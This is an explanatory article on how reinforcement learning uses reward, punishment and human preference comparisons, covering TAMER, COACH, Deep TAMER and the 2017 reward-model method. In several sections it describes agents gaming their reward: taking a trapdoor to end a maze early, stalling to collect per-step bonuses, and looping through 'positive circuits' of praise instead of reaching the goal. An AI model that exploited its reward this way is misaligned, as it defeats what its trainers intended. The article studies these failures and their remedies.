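# Learning from human preference comparisons instead of punishment signals

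## Reward, punishment and comparison as training signals

In learning from human preferences, people compare two examples of an AI system's behaviour and say which is better. A separate network, the reward model, learns to predict their answers, and a training algorithm then adjusts the system to score higher on the reward model. An older and more obvious method is evaluative feedback, in which a person watches one behaviour at a time and marks it good or bad. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (Hamdan and Yuret, 2025) describes learning from human feedback as the last of three phases in training a language model, after learning to predict text and to imitate example answers.

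Whether moving from the older method to the newer one means giving up punishment depends on how punishment is defined for a program that adjusts numbers.

### How a reward changes a policy

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. The policy assigns a probability to each action available in a given situation, such as a robot's possible movements or the words or word fragments a language model could produce next. After an action, the algorithm receives a number called the reward, which may be positive, negative or zero. Calling it a reward does not imply that the system experiences anything.

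Reinforcement learning algorithms are designed to increase the return, which is the sum of the rewards from a given moment to the end of the episode (one run of the task), rather than any single reward. Many algorithms also give less weight to more distant rewards, using a discount factor between 0 and 1. Because the return includes later rewards, a chess program can learn to give up its queen if doing so wins the game.

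To decide whether an action deserves more probability, the algorithm needs something to measure it against. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, give the standard definition of the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in situation s and following the policy afterwards, and V(s) is the expected return from s when the policy also chooses the first action. The advantage is therefore how much better or worse an action is than the policy's average in that situation.

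A policy-gradient update uses this number to change the policy's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, which the formula calls θ:

change in θ = α · A(s, a) · ∇ log π(a|s)

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in situation s, and α is a small step size. The last factor is the direction that raises this probability fastest, and the logarithm keeps actions from gaining extra weight just because they come up often. The step makes the action more probable if the advantage is positive, and less probable if it is negative, in which case it is called a negative update.

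### The sign of a reward is relative

Suppose a policy picks two actions, A and B, equally often, and receives a reward of −3 for A and −1 for B. The average reward is −2, so A has an advantage of −1 and B has an advantage of +1. Adding 4 to both rewards makes them +1 and +3 and raises the average to +2, which leaves the advantages unchanged. The policy therefore learns the same thing, even though the rewards look like punishments in the first case and treats in the second.

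The same holds on average even if the algorithm skips the subtraction and multiplies by the raw reward. Suppose the policy keeps a score for each action and uses the usual exponential rule to give higher-scoring actions higher probabilities. The table shows how far A's score moves after one sample, in units of the step size.

| Rewards for A and B | After sampling A | After sampling B | Average |
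|---|---|---|---|
| −3 and −1, nothing subtracted | −1.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| +1 and +3, nothing subtracted | +0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Either pair, average subtracted | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The average is the same because probabilities must sum to one. A constant shared by every action pushes all the probabilities up or down together, but their total is fixed, so the pushes cancel. MacGlashan and colleagues state more generally that the algorithm may subtract any quantity that does not depend on the action. Subtracting does affect the noise, however. When all rewards are positive and nothing is subtracted, sampling A, the worse action, raises its score, and the error remains until samples of B correct it.

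PPO and GRPO, two common algorithms for training language models, subtract the average reward in each batch from every reward in it, as Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) note in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*. In the setting they study, an automatic checker gives +1 to a correct answer and −1 to a wrong one. If three quarters of the answers in a batch are right, the average is +0.5, and subtracting it turns a wrong answer's −1 into −1.5. If only a quarter are right, the average is −0.5, and the same −1 becomes −0.5.

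People's marks are also partly relative to the behaviour they have already seen. MacGlashan and colleagues asked workers on an online marketplace to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. After each step, the worker moved a slider that ran from a mild electric shock (−50) through "do nothing" to praise and treats (+50). In the first two episodes, some workers saw a bad dog that walked straight across the green squares, some saw a middling dog that took a detour, and some saw a good dog that took the shortest permitted route. In the third episode, every dog took the detour. Workers who had seen the bad dog gave its first step an average of +9.8, compared with −18.3 from those who had seen the middling dog and −10.8 from those who had seen the good one.

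MacGlashan and colleagues consider the advantage a good model of such feedback, but the fit looks loose. A dog that repeats its usual detour does no better or worse than its own average, so a strict advantage would be about zero, yet the workers scolded it. Only the bad-dog group differed reliably from the other two. The workers seem to have judged the step partly against the dog's past and partly against the route they wanted. Either way, whether a mark was positive or negative did not depend on the step alone.

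### When the sign does matter

The argument above assumes that adding a constant to every reward shifts all the options equally. This fails when the agent controls how long an episode lasts. Consider a maze with a reward of 10 for reaching the goal and −1 for every step, a common way to encourage speed. If the shortest route takes 12 steps, it earns 10 − 12 = −2. If the maze also has a trapdoor one step from the start that ends the episode, falling through it earns −1, so the best policy is to take the trapdoor. Without the step penalty, the route would earn 10 and the trapdoor 0. The trapdoor becomes the better option once the penalty exceeds 10/11, or about 0.91 per step.

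A per-step bonus fails in the opposite direction, by rewarding delay. At +1 per step, the 12-step route earns 22, but a policy that wanders for 50 steps before reaching the goal earns 60. Without a time limit, the highest-scoring policy never reaches the goal.

De Asis, Elsayed and He (2026), in *Extending Differential Temporal Difference Methods for Episodic Problems*, give the general reason why adding a constant to every reward can change the ranking of policies. The constant's effect on the return depends on how many steps remain, which varies with the situation and the action. In a task that never ends, a constant c adds the same amount, c/(1 − γ), to the return of every option, where γ is the discount factor. For tasks that end, they treat the constant as if it continued forever and add its remaining discounted sum at the final step. With γ = 0.9 and a penalty of 1 per step, the penalty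 at the final step is 10 instead of 1. The discounted total is then −10 for an episode of any length, so the penalty doesn't change the ranking of policies.

A single reward for a whole episode avoids the problem as well, because a constant then enters the return only once (leaving discounting aside). A checker that gives one mark to a finished answer works this way. But if a trainer marks every step and an algorithm adds up the marks as reward, the same problem can occur. In an experiment by Ho, Littman and colleagues, reported in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, 36 of 39 people gave feedback that a learner could have collected endlessly by walking in a circle. Ho and colleagues conclude that people mostly intend praise as a comment on whether an action was correct, not as something for the learner to accumulate.

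### Punishment and negative reinforcement

Psychologists define reinforcement and punishment by how they affect the behaviour they follow. *Working Dog Training for the Twenty-First Century*, a review of research on dog training, gives the usual definitions. Reinforcement makes a behaviour more likely, and punishment makes it less likely. Either is "positive" if it adds a stimulus and "negative" if it takes one away.

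| | Behaviour becomes more frequent | Behaviour becomes less frequent |
|---|---|---|
| The consequence adds something | Positive reinforcement: a dog sits and gets a treat | Positive punishment: a dog jumps up and gets a scolding |
| The consequence removes something | Negative reinforcement: a driver buckles up and the alarm stops | Negative punishment: a puppy bites and the game ends |

Negative reinforcement strengthens a behaviour by removing something unpleasant. Many people think it means punishment, and *Rethinking Negative Reinforcement in Zoo Animal Welfare* attributes this to the word "negative", which in behaviour analysis refers only to the removal, not to the trainer's intent or the animal's welfare.

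Machine-learning papers use "negative reinforcement" differently from psychologists. Zhu and colleagues split training with a right-or-wrong checker into "positive sample reinforcement", which raises the probability of correct answers, and "negative sample reinforcement", which lowers the probability of wrong ones. Negative sample reinforcement makes a behaviour rarer and removes nothing unpleasant, so the psychological term for it would be punishment. From here on, "punishment" means a negative mark that someone gives to a behaviour to make it rarer. A training step that lowers a behaviour's probability is called a "negative update", whatever mark led to it.

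The review of dog training reports a debate over whether to drop the distinction between adding and removing a stimulus. One difficulty is that withholding a reward for one behaviour also makes the alternative look better. *Medial prefrontal cortex suppresses reward-seeking behavior with risk of punishment*, a neuroscience paper, argues that a missing reward works less as a punishment for acting than as a reinforcer for doing nothing, whereas a puff of air clearly punished the act. The paper suggests that the brain may handle the two cases by distinct mechanisms. A policy-gradient algorithm uses a single number for both, and when there are only two possible actions, lowering the probability of one raises the probability of the other by the same amount.

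### Three contrasts

Discussions of comparisons and punishment tend to conflate three choices that a designer can make separately. The first is whether a person or an automatic check judges the behaviour. The second is whether the judgement is absolute, rating one behaviour on its own, or relative, ranking one behaviour against another. The third is whether the resulting update raises or lowers the probability of the behaviour that the policy tried. Most combinations of these choices exist or are easy to imagine.

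| Training signal | Judge | Form of judgement | Direction of updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trainer praises and scolds single actions | Human | Absolute | Up and down |
| A checker marks answers +1 or −1 | Automatic | Absolute | Up and down, or one of them alone |
| A person picks the better of two answers, and a reward model learns from the choices | Human | Relative | Up and down |
| A person picks the better of two answers, and the policy only imitates the winner | Human | Relative | Up |
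| A stopwatch shows which of two programs runs faster | Automatic | Relative | Depends on the algorithm |

When comparisons replace punishment, the judge no longer has to decide where good ends and bad begins, or keep that line in the same place from day to day. But the reward then has no natural zero. Suppose a judge prefers one 20-step segment (a short clip of behaviour) to another of the same length. Adding 1 to the reward of every step raises both totals by 20 and leaves the preference unchanged. Comparisons between segments of equal length therefore cannot settle whether an ordinary step should earn −1 or +1. This is harmless for most purposes, for the reasons given above, but in the maze with the trapdoor the designer has to fix the zero by some other means.

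Replacing punishment with preference comparisons need not change the direction of the updates. Suppose a person prefers answer X to answer Y, and a reward model trained on many such choices scores X at 3 and Y at 1. The algorithm subtracts the average of 2, which gives Y an advantage of −1, so the next update makes Y less probable even though nobody punished the system. According to Hamdan and Yuret, a language model is first exposed to negative examples in the preference phase, when rejected answers enter the training. Even a trainer who only gives praise produces negative updates once the algorithm subtracts the average, because unpraised answers fall below it.

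## Before 2017: training agents by praise and scolding

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing suggested building a machine with a mind as simple as a child's and then teaching it, partly through two signals. A punishment signal would make whatever had just happened less likely to recur, and a reward signal would make it more likely. Turing noted that this did not assume the machine had feelings. He also thought a teacher would need other channels, because a pupil who gets only rewards and punishments can receive no more information than their number allows.

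When researchers began to train software agents by praise and scolding, people's patience still limited how much feedback they could give. A reinforcement learning algorithm may need hundreds or thousands of attempts at a task, and few people would sit through them all, pressing a button after every move.

### TAMER: a model of the trainer's marks

One way to get more out of each mark is to predict the marks the trainer has not given. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, built a method on this idea and called it TAMER, for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement. A person watches the agent on a screen and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. The agent receives no other reward. From the key presses it learns a function Ĥ(s, a), which estimates the mark the trainer would give to action a in situation s. At every time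 step the agent does the following:

1. It collects any marks that have arrived since the previous step as a single number, h.
2. If h is not zero, it compares h with the mark the model predicted and adjusts the model to shrink the difference. If h is zero, it leaves the model alone, because the trainer may have looked away or may already be satisfied.
3. It predicts a mark for each action available in the new situation.
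4. It takes the action with the highest prediction.

The second step is ordinary regression, and it works when the trainer has time to mark each action. Tetris allows this because each action is the placement of one piece, and the agent acts less than once per second. The other test was Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a car must rock back and forth between two hills to build enough momentum to reach the top. The agent acts about every 150 milliseconds in Mountain Car, so it has taken several more actions by the time a person reacts.

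TAMER therefore spreads each mark over recent steps. It assumes a distribution of reaction times, and a step's share of the credit is the probability that the trainer was reacting to that step. For Mountain Car, Knox and Stone assumed that any delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was equally likely. Suppose a key press arrives just as a step ends. That step began only 0.15 seconds ago, too recently for anyone to have reacted to it, so it gets no credit. The step before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each. The model is a weighted sum, and the update is

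x = Σ c_t f_t

w ← w + α (h − w · x) x

Here f_t is a list of numbers describing the situation and action at step t, c_t is that step's share of the credit, w holds the model's weights and α is the step size. The model predicts w · x for the blend of recent steps, and the update moves this prediction closer to h.

Learning algorithms usually try some actions at random, in case a better one exists. Knox and Stone found that TAMER didn't need to do this on either task, because scolding also leads the agent to try other actions. Each disapproving key press lowers the prediction for the current action, and once another action has a higher prediction, the agent tries that one. This fails if the trainer doesn't know which actions are good.

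The agent also picks the action with the best predicted immediate mark, without adding up the marks it might collect later. Knox and Stone chose this design because the trainer has already looked ahead. A trainer who sees that giving up the queen wins a chess game can praise the move as soon as the agent makes it.

Nine people trained Tetris agents and nineteen trained Mountain Car agents. On each task, at least a quarter of the trainers could not program. After two practice runs, the Tetris trainers' agents were clearing an average of about 66 lines per game by the third game. One reinforcement learning method needed 120 games to reach 50 lines. Methods that search directly for a good policy eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but they showed no progress in the first 500 games. Most of the trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game, saying they did not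 think they could improve the agent further. In Mountain Car, the TAMER agents beat a well-tuned conventional algorithm for the first five episodes and performed about as well as it did after that.

Modelling the trainer is older than these experiments. In *TAMER*, Knox and Stone (2008) had an agent fit a model to a person's marks and choose the actions with the highest predictions. The 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues also fitted a model to human judgements, but it used comparisons instead of marks. It also used the model's output as a reward for a conventional algorithm to accumulate over time, which had worked badly with marks.

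### What happens when an agent adds up praise

Ho and colleagues designed their dog-training experiment to test whether people's feedback would work for a learner that tries to maximise it. Participants had to teach virtual dogs to reach a house by keeping to a path and staying out of a garden. Each person saw 24 different dogs take one step each, which covered every possible move on the grid. They responded to each step on a scale from a mild shock (−1) through doing nothing (0) to a few treats (+1). Ho and colleagues then combined the responses to six moves that formed a loop.

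To see how the loop yields reward, suppose a trainer gives +0.5 for every step that ends on the path and −0.5 for every step that ends in the garden.

| Move | Where the dog goes | Mark | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Along the path | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Up | Along the path | +0.5 | +1.0 |
| Right | Along the path | +0.5 | +1.5 |
| Down | Into the garden | −0.5 | +1.0 |
| Down | Through the garden | −0.5 | +0.5 |
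| Left | Back to the start of the path | +0.5 | +1.0 |

The dog still earns a positive total even though the trainer has scolded every wrong turn. The participants' actual marks for one loop added up to +1.20 on average, and the total was positive for 36 of the 39. As with the per-step bonus in the maze, a large reward at the door doesn't help if the learner values later marks as much as immediate ones, because every extra lap adds another 1.20.

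When asked whether a dog would rather have two scoldings followed by four praises or nothing at all, 92% of participants chose the scoldings and praises. So by their own account, a dog seeking praise would have walked the loop, which supports Ho and colleagues' reading of the marks as comments.

An obvious weakness of this first experiment is that nobody watched a dog go round the loop. In the second, 37 people trained a single dog over eight simulated days. Ho and colleagues had fixed its moves in advance, so that it wandered at random on the first two days, walked perfectly on the sixth and seventh, and took the loop on the eighth. Praise for correct steps shrank over the days but did not disappear. The total for the loop was lower than in the first experiment, averaging +0.67, but 24 of the 37 trainers still gave a positive total. About a third of them would therefore have avoided this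 particular loop, but the method is still poor because it fails with the other two thirds.

People also differed in which steps they praised. In the first experiment, 17 participants praised correct steps and scolded wrong ones. Another 17 praised any step that stayed on the path, even one leading away from the house. A learner that adds up this second kind of feedback can keep collecting praise by pacing back and forth between two path tiles, without entering the garden. TAMER's short-sighted agent would have trouble too, because if both directions along the path draw the same praise, the feedback gives it no basis for heading toward the house.

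### Praise as information

If praise and scolding are comments on behaviour, a learner should respond to them differently than to food or injury. Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) argue this in *Social is special* with the example of a student whose mentor praises short, clear sentences. After the student graduates and the mentor stops reading his work, he keeps writing that way. A learner that only maximised praise would probably drift back to its old habits, as an animal stops taking a path that no longer leads to food. The student keeps the style because he took the praise as evidence about good writing, and that evidence still holds after the praise ends.

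The two readings differ most in how they treat silence. A learner that adds up rewards counts silence as zero, which is worse than expected after a run of praise. If the learner instead treats marks as information, silence may only mean that the teacher has nothing to add. TAMER follows the second reading by skipping the update when no mark arrives.

*Social is special* uses the distinction to explain why several research programmes had disappointing results. In the 1950s and 1960s, psychologists tried to use conditioning principles found in animals to explain how children become socialised, but the approach lost support. Computer scientists who let people train reward-maximising programs found that the programs often unlearned what they were taught or picked up unintended behaviour.

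The simplest version of the communication theory, in which praise means "correct" and scolding means "incorrect", doesn't fully fit the dog-training data either. It doesn't explain why so many people praised harmless steps in the wrong direction, or why praise tapered off as the dog improved.

### Positive circuits and their remedies

Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, called loops like the one in the garden "positive circuits" and traced them to trainers' habit of giving more praise than scolding. In the records of 46 people who had trained TAMER agents on Tetris or Mountain Car, praise outweighed scolding in 45 cases and equaled it in the other. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents could not clear ten lines per game had given more praise than scolding.

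Praise of this kind gives an agent a reason not to finish its task, because reaching the goal ends the episode and any further reward. If the agent can find a loop that yields an average reward of 0.5 per step, and its discount factor γ is 0.99, then staying in the loop is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.99) = 50.

Knox and Stone tested this first with the 19 models of trainers' marks left over from Mountain Car. They used each model's predictions as the reward for a conventional algorithm and varied the discount factor. With γ = 1, where future marks count in full, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance on the task, and with γ = 0.99, 18 did. However, the trainers had been marking a short-sighted agent and might have marked a far-sighted one differently.

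Knox and Stone also ran the test live, with online workers training a simulated robot to find water in a 30-cell maze where the shortest route took 19 moves. Each worker got a robot with one of five discount factors, which set how much weight future reward received. Robots that gave future reward more weight reached the water less often. After training, 35 of the 42 reward models contained at least one positive circuit, a loop of moves that earned net positive reward.

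The workers did adapt their feedback. Every trainer of the short-sighted robot gave more praise than scolding, but most gave more scolding than praise when γ was 0.99 or 1. At each discount factor, the robots that never reached the water were the ones with the highest ratio of praise to scolding. One worker reported that the robot barely responded to the reward key and that only the punishment key worked. An algorithm that adds up marks can push its trainers towards punishment, because negative marks give the agent a reason to finish. Punishment was still unreliable, as half of the trainers who mostly scolded created a positive circuit anyway.

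One remedy is to make the agent short-sighted, as TAMER does. An agent with γ = 0 has no reason to protect future rewards. Earlier researchers had moved in this direction without identifying the reason. Programmers who write their own reward functions rarely set γ below 0.9, but several projects with human trainers had used values between 0.7 and 0.9. The drawback is that the trainer has to specify the behaviour step by step, because the model cannot represent a goal beyond the next action.

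Another remedy is to keep the robot far-sighted but make the task continuous. When the robot reaches the water, it returns to the start, and the learning algorithm does not treat this as an ending. Surplus praise at every step then adds the same amount to every policy's value, so it no longer counts against policies that reach the goal. In this version, robots with γ = 0.99 did as well as short-sighted ones. They also learned something about the goal itself, since 18 of the 19 that workers had trained successfully could reach the water from each of ten cells off the usual route. When Knox and Stone blocked that route, 9 of the 19 found another way, while none of the robots with γ below 0.9 did.

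Knox and Stone considered and rejected allowing only negative marks. This approach works if every way of ending the task is a success, but if failure is closer than the goal, the agent will fail as quickly as it can, as in the maze with the trapdoor. They also mentioned, but did not test, continuing to reward the agent after it reaches the goal, an idea close to the final-step correction that De Asis and colleagues worked out in 2026.

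In the unbroken task, the maze was small enough for the algorithm to recalculate the value of every cell about 40 times per step, which is impossible in a large task. Knox and Stone therefore tried an algorithm that mostly updates the values of places near the agent, as many practical algorithms do, and success fell sharply. They suspected that praise had raised the value of places the agent had already visited, while places it had never seen kept their starting value of zero, so the agent stayed where it was. For practical use, they recommended short-sighted learning.

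### COACH: marks as advantages

Making the agent short-sighted does not remove another of TAMER's assumptions, that an action in a given situation has one correct mark. The virtual dog experiment by MacGlashan and colleagues contradicts this. People trained good, middling and bad dogs, and they praised or scolded the same step depending on how the dog had behaved before. Knox and Stone had already guessed in 2009 that trainers would raise their standards as the agent improved, so they recommended a learning method that could adapt to changing feedback.

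Following the target can undo what the agent has learned. MacGlashan and colleagues showed this on a robot that was supposed to stay still whenever it saw a ball and drive forward if it saw only a cylinder. The trainer first rewarded it for staying with a rapid burst of key presses, which the algorithm added together. Suppose the model then predicted a reward of 5 for staying and 2 for driving forward. Later the robot correctly stayed, and the trainer gave a single reward of 1. TAMER treats this as the correct value for staying, so it lowers its prediction even though the trainer gave praise. Once the prediction falls below 2, the robot drives forward.

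MacGlashan and colleagues' alternative, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), does without a model of the trainer. It starts from the policy-gradient update, in which the advantage of an action decides whether its probability goes up or down. Normally an algorithm has to estimate the advantage from rewards. COACH takes the trainer's mark, f, to be an estimate of it already:

change in θ = α · f · ∇ log π(a|s)

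Any positive mark makes the action more probable, any negative mark makes it less probable, and giving no mark changes nothing. The agent doesn't add marks into a sum of future rewards, so it has no reason to walk in circles to collect them.

The advantage also explains why trainers mark the same action differently as the pupil improves, which would look inconsistent if each action had one correct mark. Suppose three actions lead to expected returns of 0, 5 and 10. A policy that almost always takes the worst action averages about 0, so the middle action has an advantage of about +5, and a trainer would praise it. Once the policy almost always takes the best action, the average is about 10, so the middle action has an advantage of about −5, and the trainer would scold it. The best action's advantage has also shrunk to almost zero, which matches trainers' habit of no longer praising what the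 pupil has mastered.

The language-model algorithms that Zhu and colleagues describe make a similar adjustment by subtracting the average reward in each batch, while COACH leaves the subtraction to the trainer's judgement. If the trainer's marks equal the advantage on average, or differ from it only by an amount that doesn't depend on the action, the update leads to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve. A real trainer cannot see the policy's probabilities and has to guess them from behaviour. The workers who scolded a middling dog for repeating its usual detour did not give exact advantages, so the guarantee is best taken as a reason to expect COACH to work with trainers whose marks come close to the advantage.

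MacGlashan and colleagues tried COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, which chose an action every 33 milliseconds. The trainer held a game controller with buttons for +1, −1 and +4. COACH applied each signal to what the robot had been doing about 0.2 seconds earlier and, with decreasing strength, to its earlier actions. The strength halved in a little under half a second for +1 and −1, but took almost four minutes to halve for +4, so one press of the +4 button could reward a whole sequence of actions.

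The robot learned five behaviours, each in less than two minutes, including the time spent checking the result. Three were simple reactions to a pink ball: following it, hiding from it, and approaching it from afar but backing away when close. The other two behaviours combined skills. For one, the trainer taught the robot to follow the ball, then used the ball to lure it to a cylinder and pressed +4 when it arrived. Afterwards the robot drove to the cylinder without the ball. TAMER learned the three simple behaviours but failed at the two combined ones.

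The comparison used a single trainer, who was one of the paper's authors and used the techniques that COACH was designed to support. The robot also relied on visual features built by hand around the colours of the ball and the cylinder. The experiment shows convincingly that a person can teach a physical robot several behaviours by praise and scolding within minutes, but it does not test whether someone without the trainer's experience could do the same.

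### What immediate feedback offers

Despite these difficulties, marking single actions has advantages over judging a whole clip of behaviour afterwards. A mark arrives within a second or so and applies to one action or a short run of them, so the algorithm can easily work out which action earned it. The agent changes while the trainer watches, so the trainer can turn to whatever still needs correcting. People can also mark behaviour they could not produce themselves, such as flying a helicopter, as long as they can tell whether it is going well.

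Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, applied the method to the Atari game Bowling, where the agent sees only the screen. This answered an early objection that the method had worked only when a few well-chosen numbers could describe the situation. Two successive images make 51,200 numbers, far too many to learn from a few minutes of a trainer's key presses. Warnell and colleagues therefore first trained a neural network, without any human marks, to compress the images into 100 numbers and reconstruct the images from them. The trainer's marks were then needed only to train a smaller network that predicted feedback from those 100 numbers. The algorithm also stored past marks and learned from them repeatedly.

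After 15 minutes of feedback, the agents often outscored the people who had trained them. Several conventional deep reinforcement learning methods scored only 35 to 70 out of a possible 270 points after days of training.

Warnell and colleagues contrasted their method, Deep TAMER, with the comparison-based method of Christiano and colleagues from the same year. They reported that the latter needed about 10 million simulator steps while people were giving judgements. Deep TAMER needed a few thousand steps and ran on an ordinary laptop. The contrast is fair for a robot that has no simulator, but Deep TAMER itself used simulated play to train its image compressor. It was also tested on only one game, which is little evidence of how it would perform on others.

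The saving in computation also came with a demand on the trainer, who has to watch continuously and judge each moment as it passes because Deep TAMER applies a mark only to behaviour from the preceding four seconds. In 2009, Knox and Stone had left open the related problem of how to train an agent this way if part of its behaviour is hidden or its results only show up later.

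## 2017: fitting a reward model to human comparisons

A trainer who gives live praise and scolding has to watch for as long as the agent is learning, which can take hundreds of hours for an Atari game. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a collaboration between OpenAI and DeepMind, instead had people compare pairs of recorded clips, each one or two seconds long, and pick the better one. A reward model fitted to these choices supplied the reward for all the play that nobody watched.

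### Earlier work on ranking behaviour

Researchers had been training agents on preferences since at least 2011, partly because some outcomes have no obvious numerical value. A conventional algorithm that learns to plan cancer treatment needs a numerical reward for the patient's death, and *Programming by Feedback* (Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2014) points out that any such number is fairly arbitrary. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) adds that writing a reward function often takes a lot of knowledge about the task. *Preference-Based Policy Iteration* (Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues) used rankings of the actions available in each situation. A program produced the rankings by trying each action in simulation, so no person had to judge anything.

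In *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011) had an expert rank a robot's demonstrations of different policies. The robot used the rankings to estimate how good a new policy would be. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) added a way of choosing demonstrations so that fewer rankings would be enough. Its algorithm sorts the robot's sensor and motor readings into clusters and describes a whole run by the share of time spent in each cluster. The run's score is a weighted sum of these shares. The expert says only whether the latest run beat the best one so far, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to fit the expert's judgments.

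On the Mountain Car problem and a simulated cancer treatment, APRIL needed about 15 such answers to match a method that started from an expert's demonstration. The expert was a program in both cases. For the cancer treatment, it preferred whichever run ended with the lowest sum of tumour size and toxicity. The results therefore show how little information the algorithm needs from a consistent judge, but not how well it works when a person makes mistakes.

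Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, shortened the judge's task by showing two brief runs from the same starting point. The runs lasted ten steps in most tasks and a few seconds in a bicycle simulator. They assumed that the judge prefers the run closer to what an ideal policy would do, and errs more often when the two runs are about equally close. They also used an automated expert, and they needed a simulator that could start from any situation.

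In *Programming by Feedback*, Akrour and colleagues assumed that a judge is always right when two demonstrations differ in value by more than some threshold. Below the threshold, the chance of an error rises linearly to one half as the difference shrinks to zero. With a fixed threshold, one mistake could rule out the correct estimate of what the judge wanted, so they allowed the threshold to vary.

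Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that their basic approach follows Akrour's and that their way of asking for judgements follows Wilson's. They mainly added scale. They replaced the weighted sums with neural networks and moved to simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom and to Atari games that the agent sees only as images. They also asked people to make the comparisons, most of whom knew nothing about the algorithm. Because they showed short clips instead of whole runs, they could gather about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour and colleagues for less than ten times the human effort.

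### Three processes at once

The method maintains two neural networks, the policy and the reward model. Three processes update them:

1. The policy acts in the game or simulator. For every step, the reward model outputs a predicted reward, and a conventional reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the sum of these predictions.
2. A program cuts short segments out of the recorded behaviour, pairs them up and sends the pairs to a person, who compares them.
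3. A supervised learning algorithm adjusts the reward model to fit the comparisons collected so far.

The processes run asynchronously. The policy keeps training on the latest version of the reward model while people compare clips. The reward for a given action can therefore change during training, so Christiano and colleagues chose policy-gradient algorithms, which had worked well with changing rewards in earlier research.

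The judges saw two clips and could choose one, call a tie or say that they couldn't tell. The instructions were to choose the clip "in which better things happen" and to consider only what the clips showed. For Atari, the judges first played the game for five minutes. They also got a short guide to good and bad play, which for Space Invaders described shooting enemy ships as good and getting shot as very bad. The judges therefore had an absolute standard in mind, but they never had to score a clip or decide where bad play began.

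Labelling was fastest at the start. In the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons came from an untrained policy that moved at random. The labelling rate then fell gradually, to half its initial level after the policy had taken 2 million steps. Judges had to keep comparing clips throughout training because a better policy reaches situations that the early clips didn't show.

### From choices to rewards

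A judge's answer applies to a whole clip, but the policy needs a reward for every step. To connect the two, Christiano and colleagues add up the predicted rewards of all the steps in a clip. If the totals for two clips are R₁ and R₂, the predicted probability that a judge prefers the first is

P(1 over 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 to estimate scores from paired comparisons. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(R₁) turns it into 1 / (1 + exp(R₂ − R₁)), so the probability depends only on the difference between the totals. Chess Elo ratings work similarly, since the difference between two players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other.

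If the totals are 3 and 1, the difference is 2 and the probability is 0.88. Christiano and colleagues also assume that a judge answers at random 10% of the time, when both clips are equally likely to be chosen. This lowers the probability to 0.9 × 0.88 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.84.

| Totals of the two clips | Difference | Probability that the first wins | With 10% random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
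| 3 and 1 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| −7 and −9 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| 10 and 0 | 10 | 0.99995 | 0.95 |

The learning algorithm then adjusts the reward model to make the judges' actual answers as probable as possible. It does this by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which for one pair is

loss = −μ₁ log P(1 over 2) − μ₂ log P(2 over 1)

Here μ₁ is 1 if the judge chose the first clip and 0 if they chose the second, and μ₂ is the reverse. Both are 0.5 for a tie. The program discards pairs that the judge could not compare. With totals of 3 and 1, the loss is 0.17 if the judge picks the first clip and 1.85 if they pick the second. A tie gives a loss of 1.01, which would fall to its minimum of 0.69 if the two totals were equal.

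Reducing the loss pushes the predicted rewards up in the chosen clip and down in the other. Ignoring random answers, the size of the push is one minus the probability that the model gave to the judge's choice. In the example, it is 0.12 if the judge makes the expected choice and 0.88 otherwise. Every step in a clip gets the same push, so a single answer can't show which moment decided the judge's choice, and the model has to learn this from many clips. A step in which the agent shoots an enemy appears mostly in chosen clips, so its predicted reward rises. Uneventful steps appear in both chosen and rejected clips, so the pushes largely cancel. TAMER instead assigned credit using an assumption about how long a trainer takes to react.

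Assuming that 10% of answers are random, a figure that was not measured, makes the fit less sensitive to mistakes. Suppose the model gives two clips totals of 10 and 0, and a judge presses the wrong key. Under the plain Bradley-Terry formula, this answer has a probability of about 0.00005 and pushes the totals towards each other with a force of almost 1, the maximum. With the 10% assumption, the same mistake has a probability of about 0.05 and the push is less than 0.001, so the model hardly changes. Christiano and colleagues reason that people make some errors however obvious the choice is, whereas the earlier model in *Programming by Feedback* ruled out errors on pairs that differed by more than the threshold.

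### The missing zero point

The totals of −7 and −9 in the table give the same probabilities as 3 and 1, so fitting the reward model doesn't determine its zero point. In Atari, where each clip has 25 steps, subtracting 0.4 from every step's reward turns 3 and 1 into −7 and −9.

Christiano and colleagues set the zero point by convention, shifting the predicted rewards so that they average zero, and also rescale them to a constant spread. If the clips with totals of 3 and 1 were the only data, their steps' rewards would average 0.12 and 0.04, for an overall average of 0.08. After the shift, the steps in the winning clip would average +0.04 and those in the losing clip −0.04. The policy therefore receives negative numbers for below-average behaviour.

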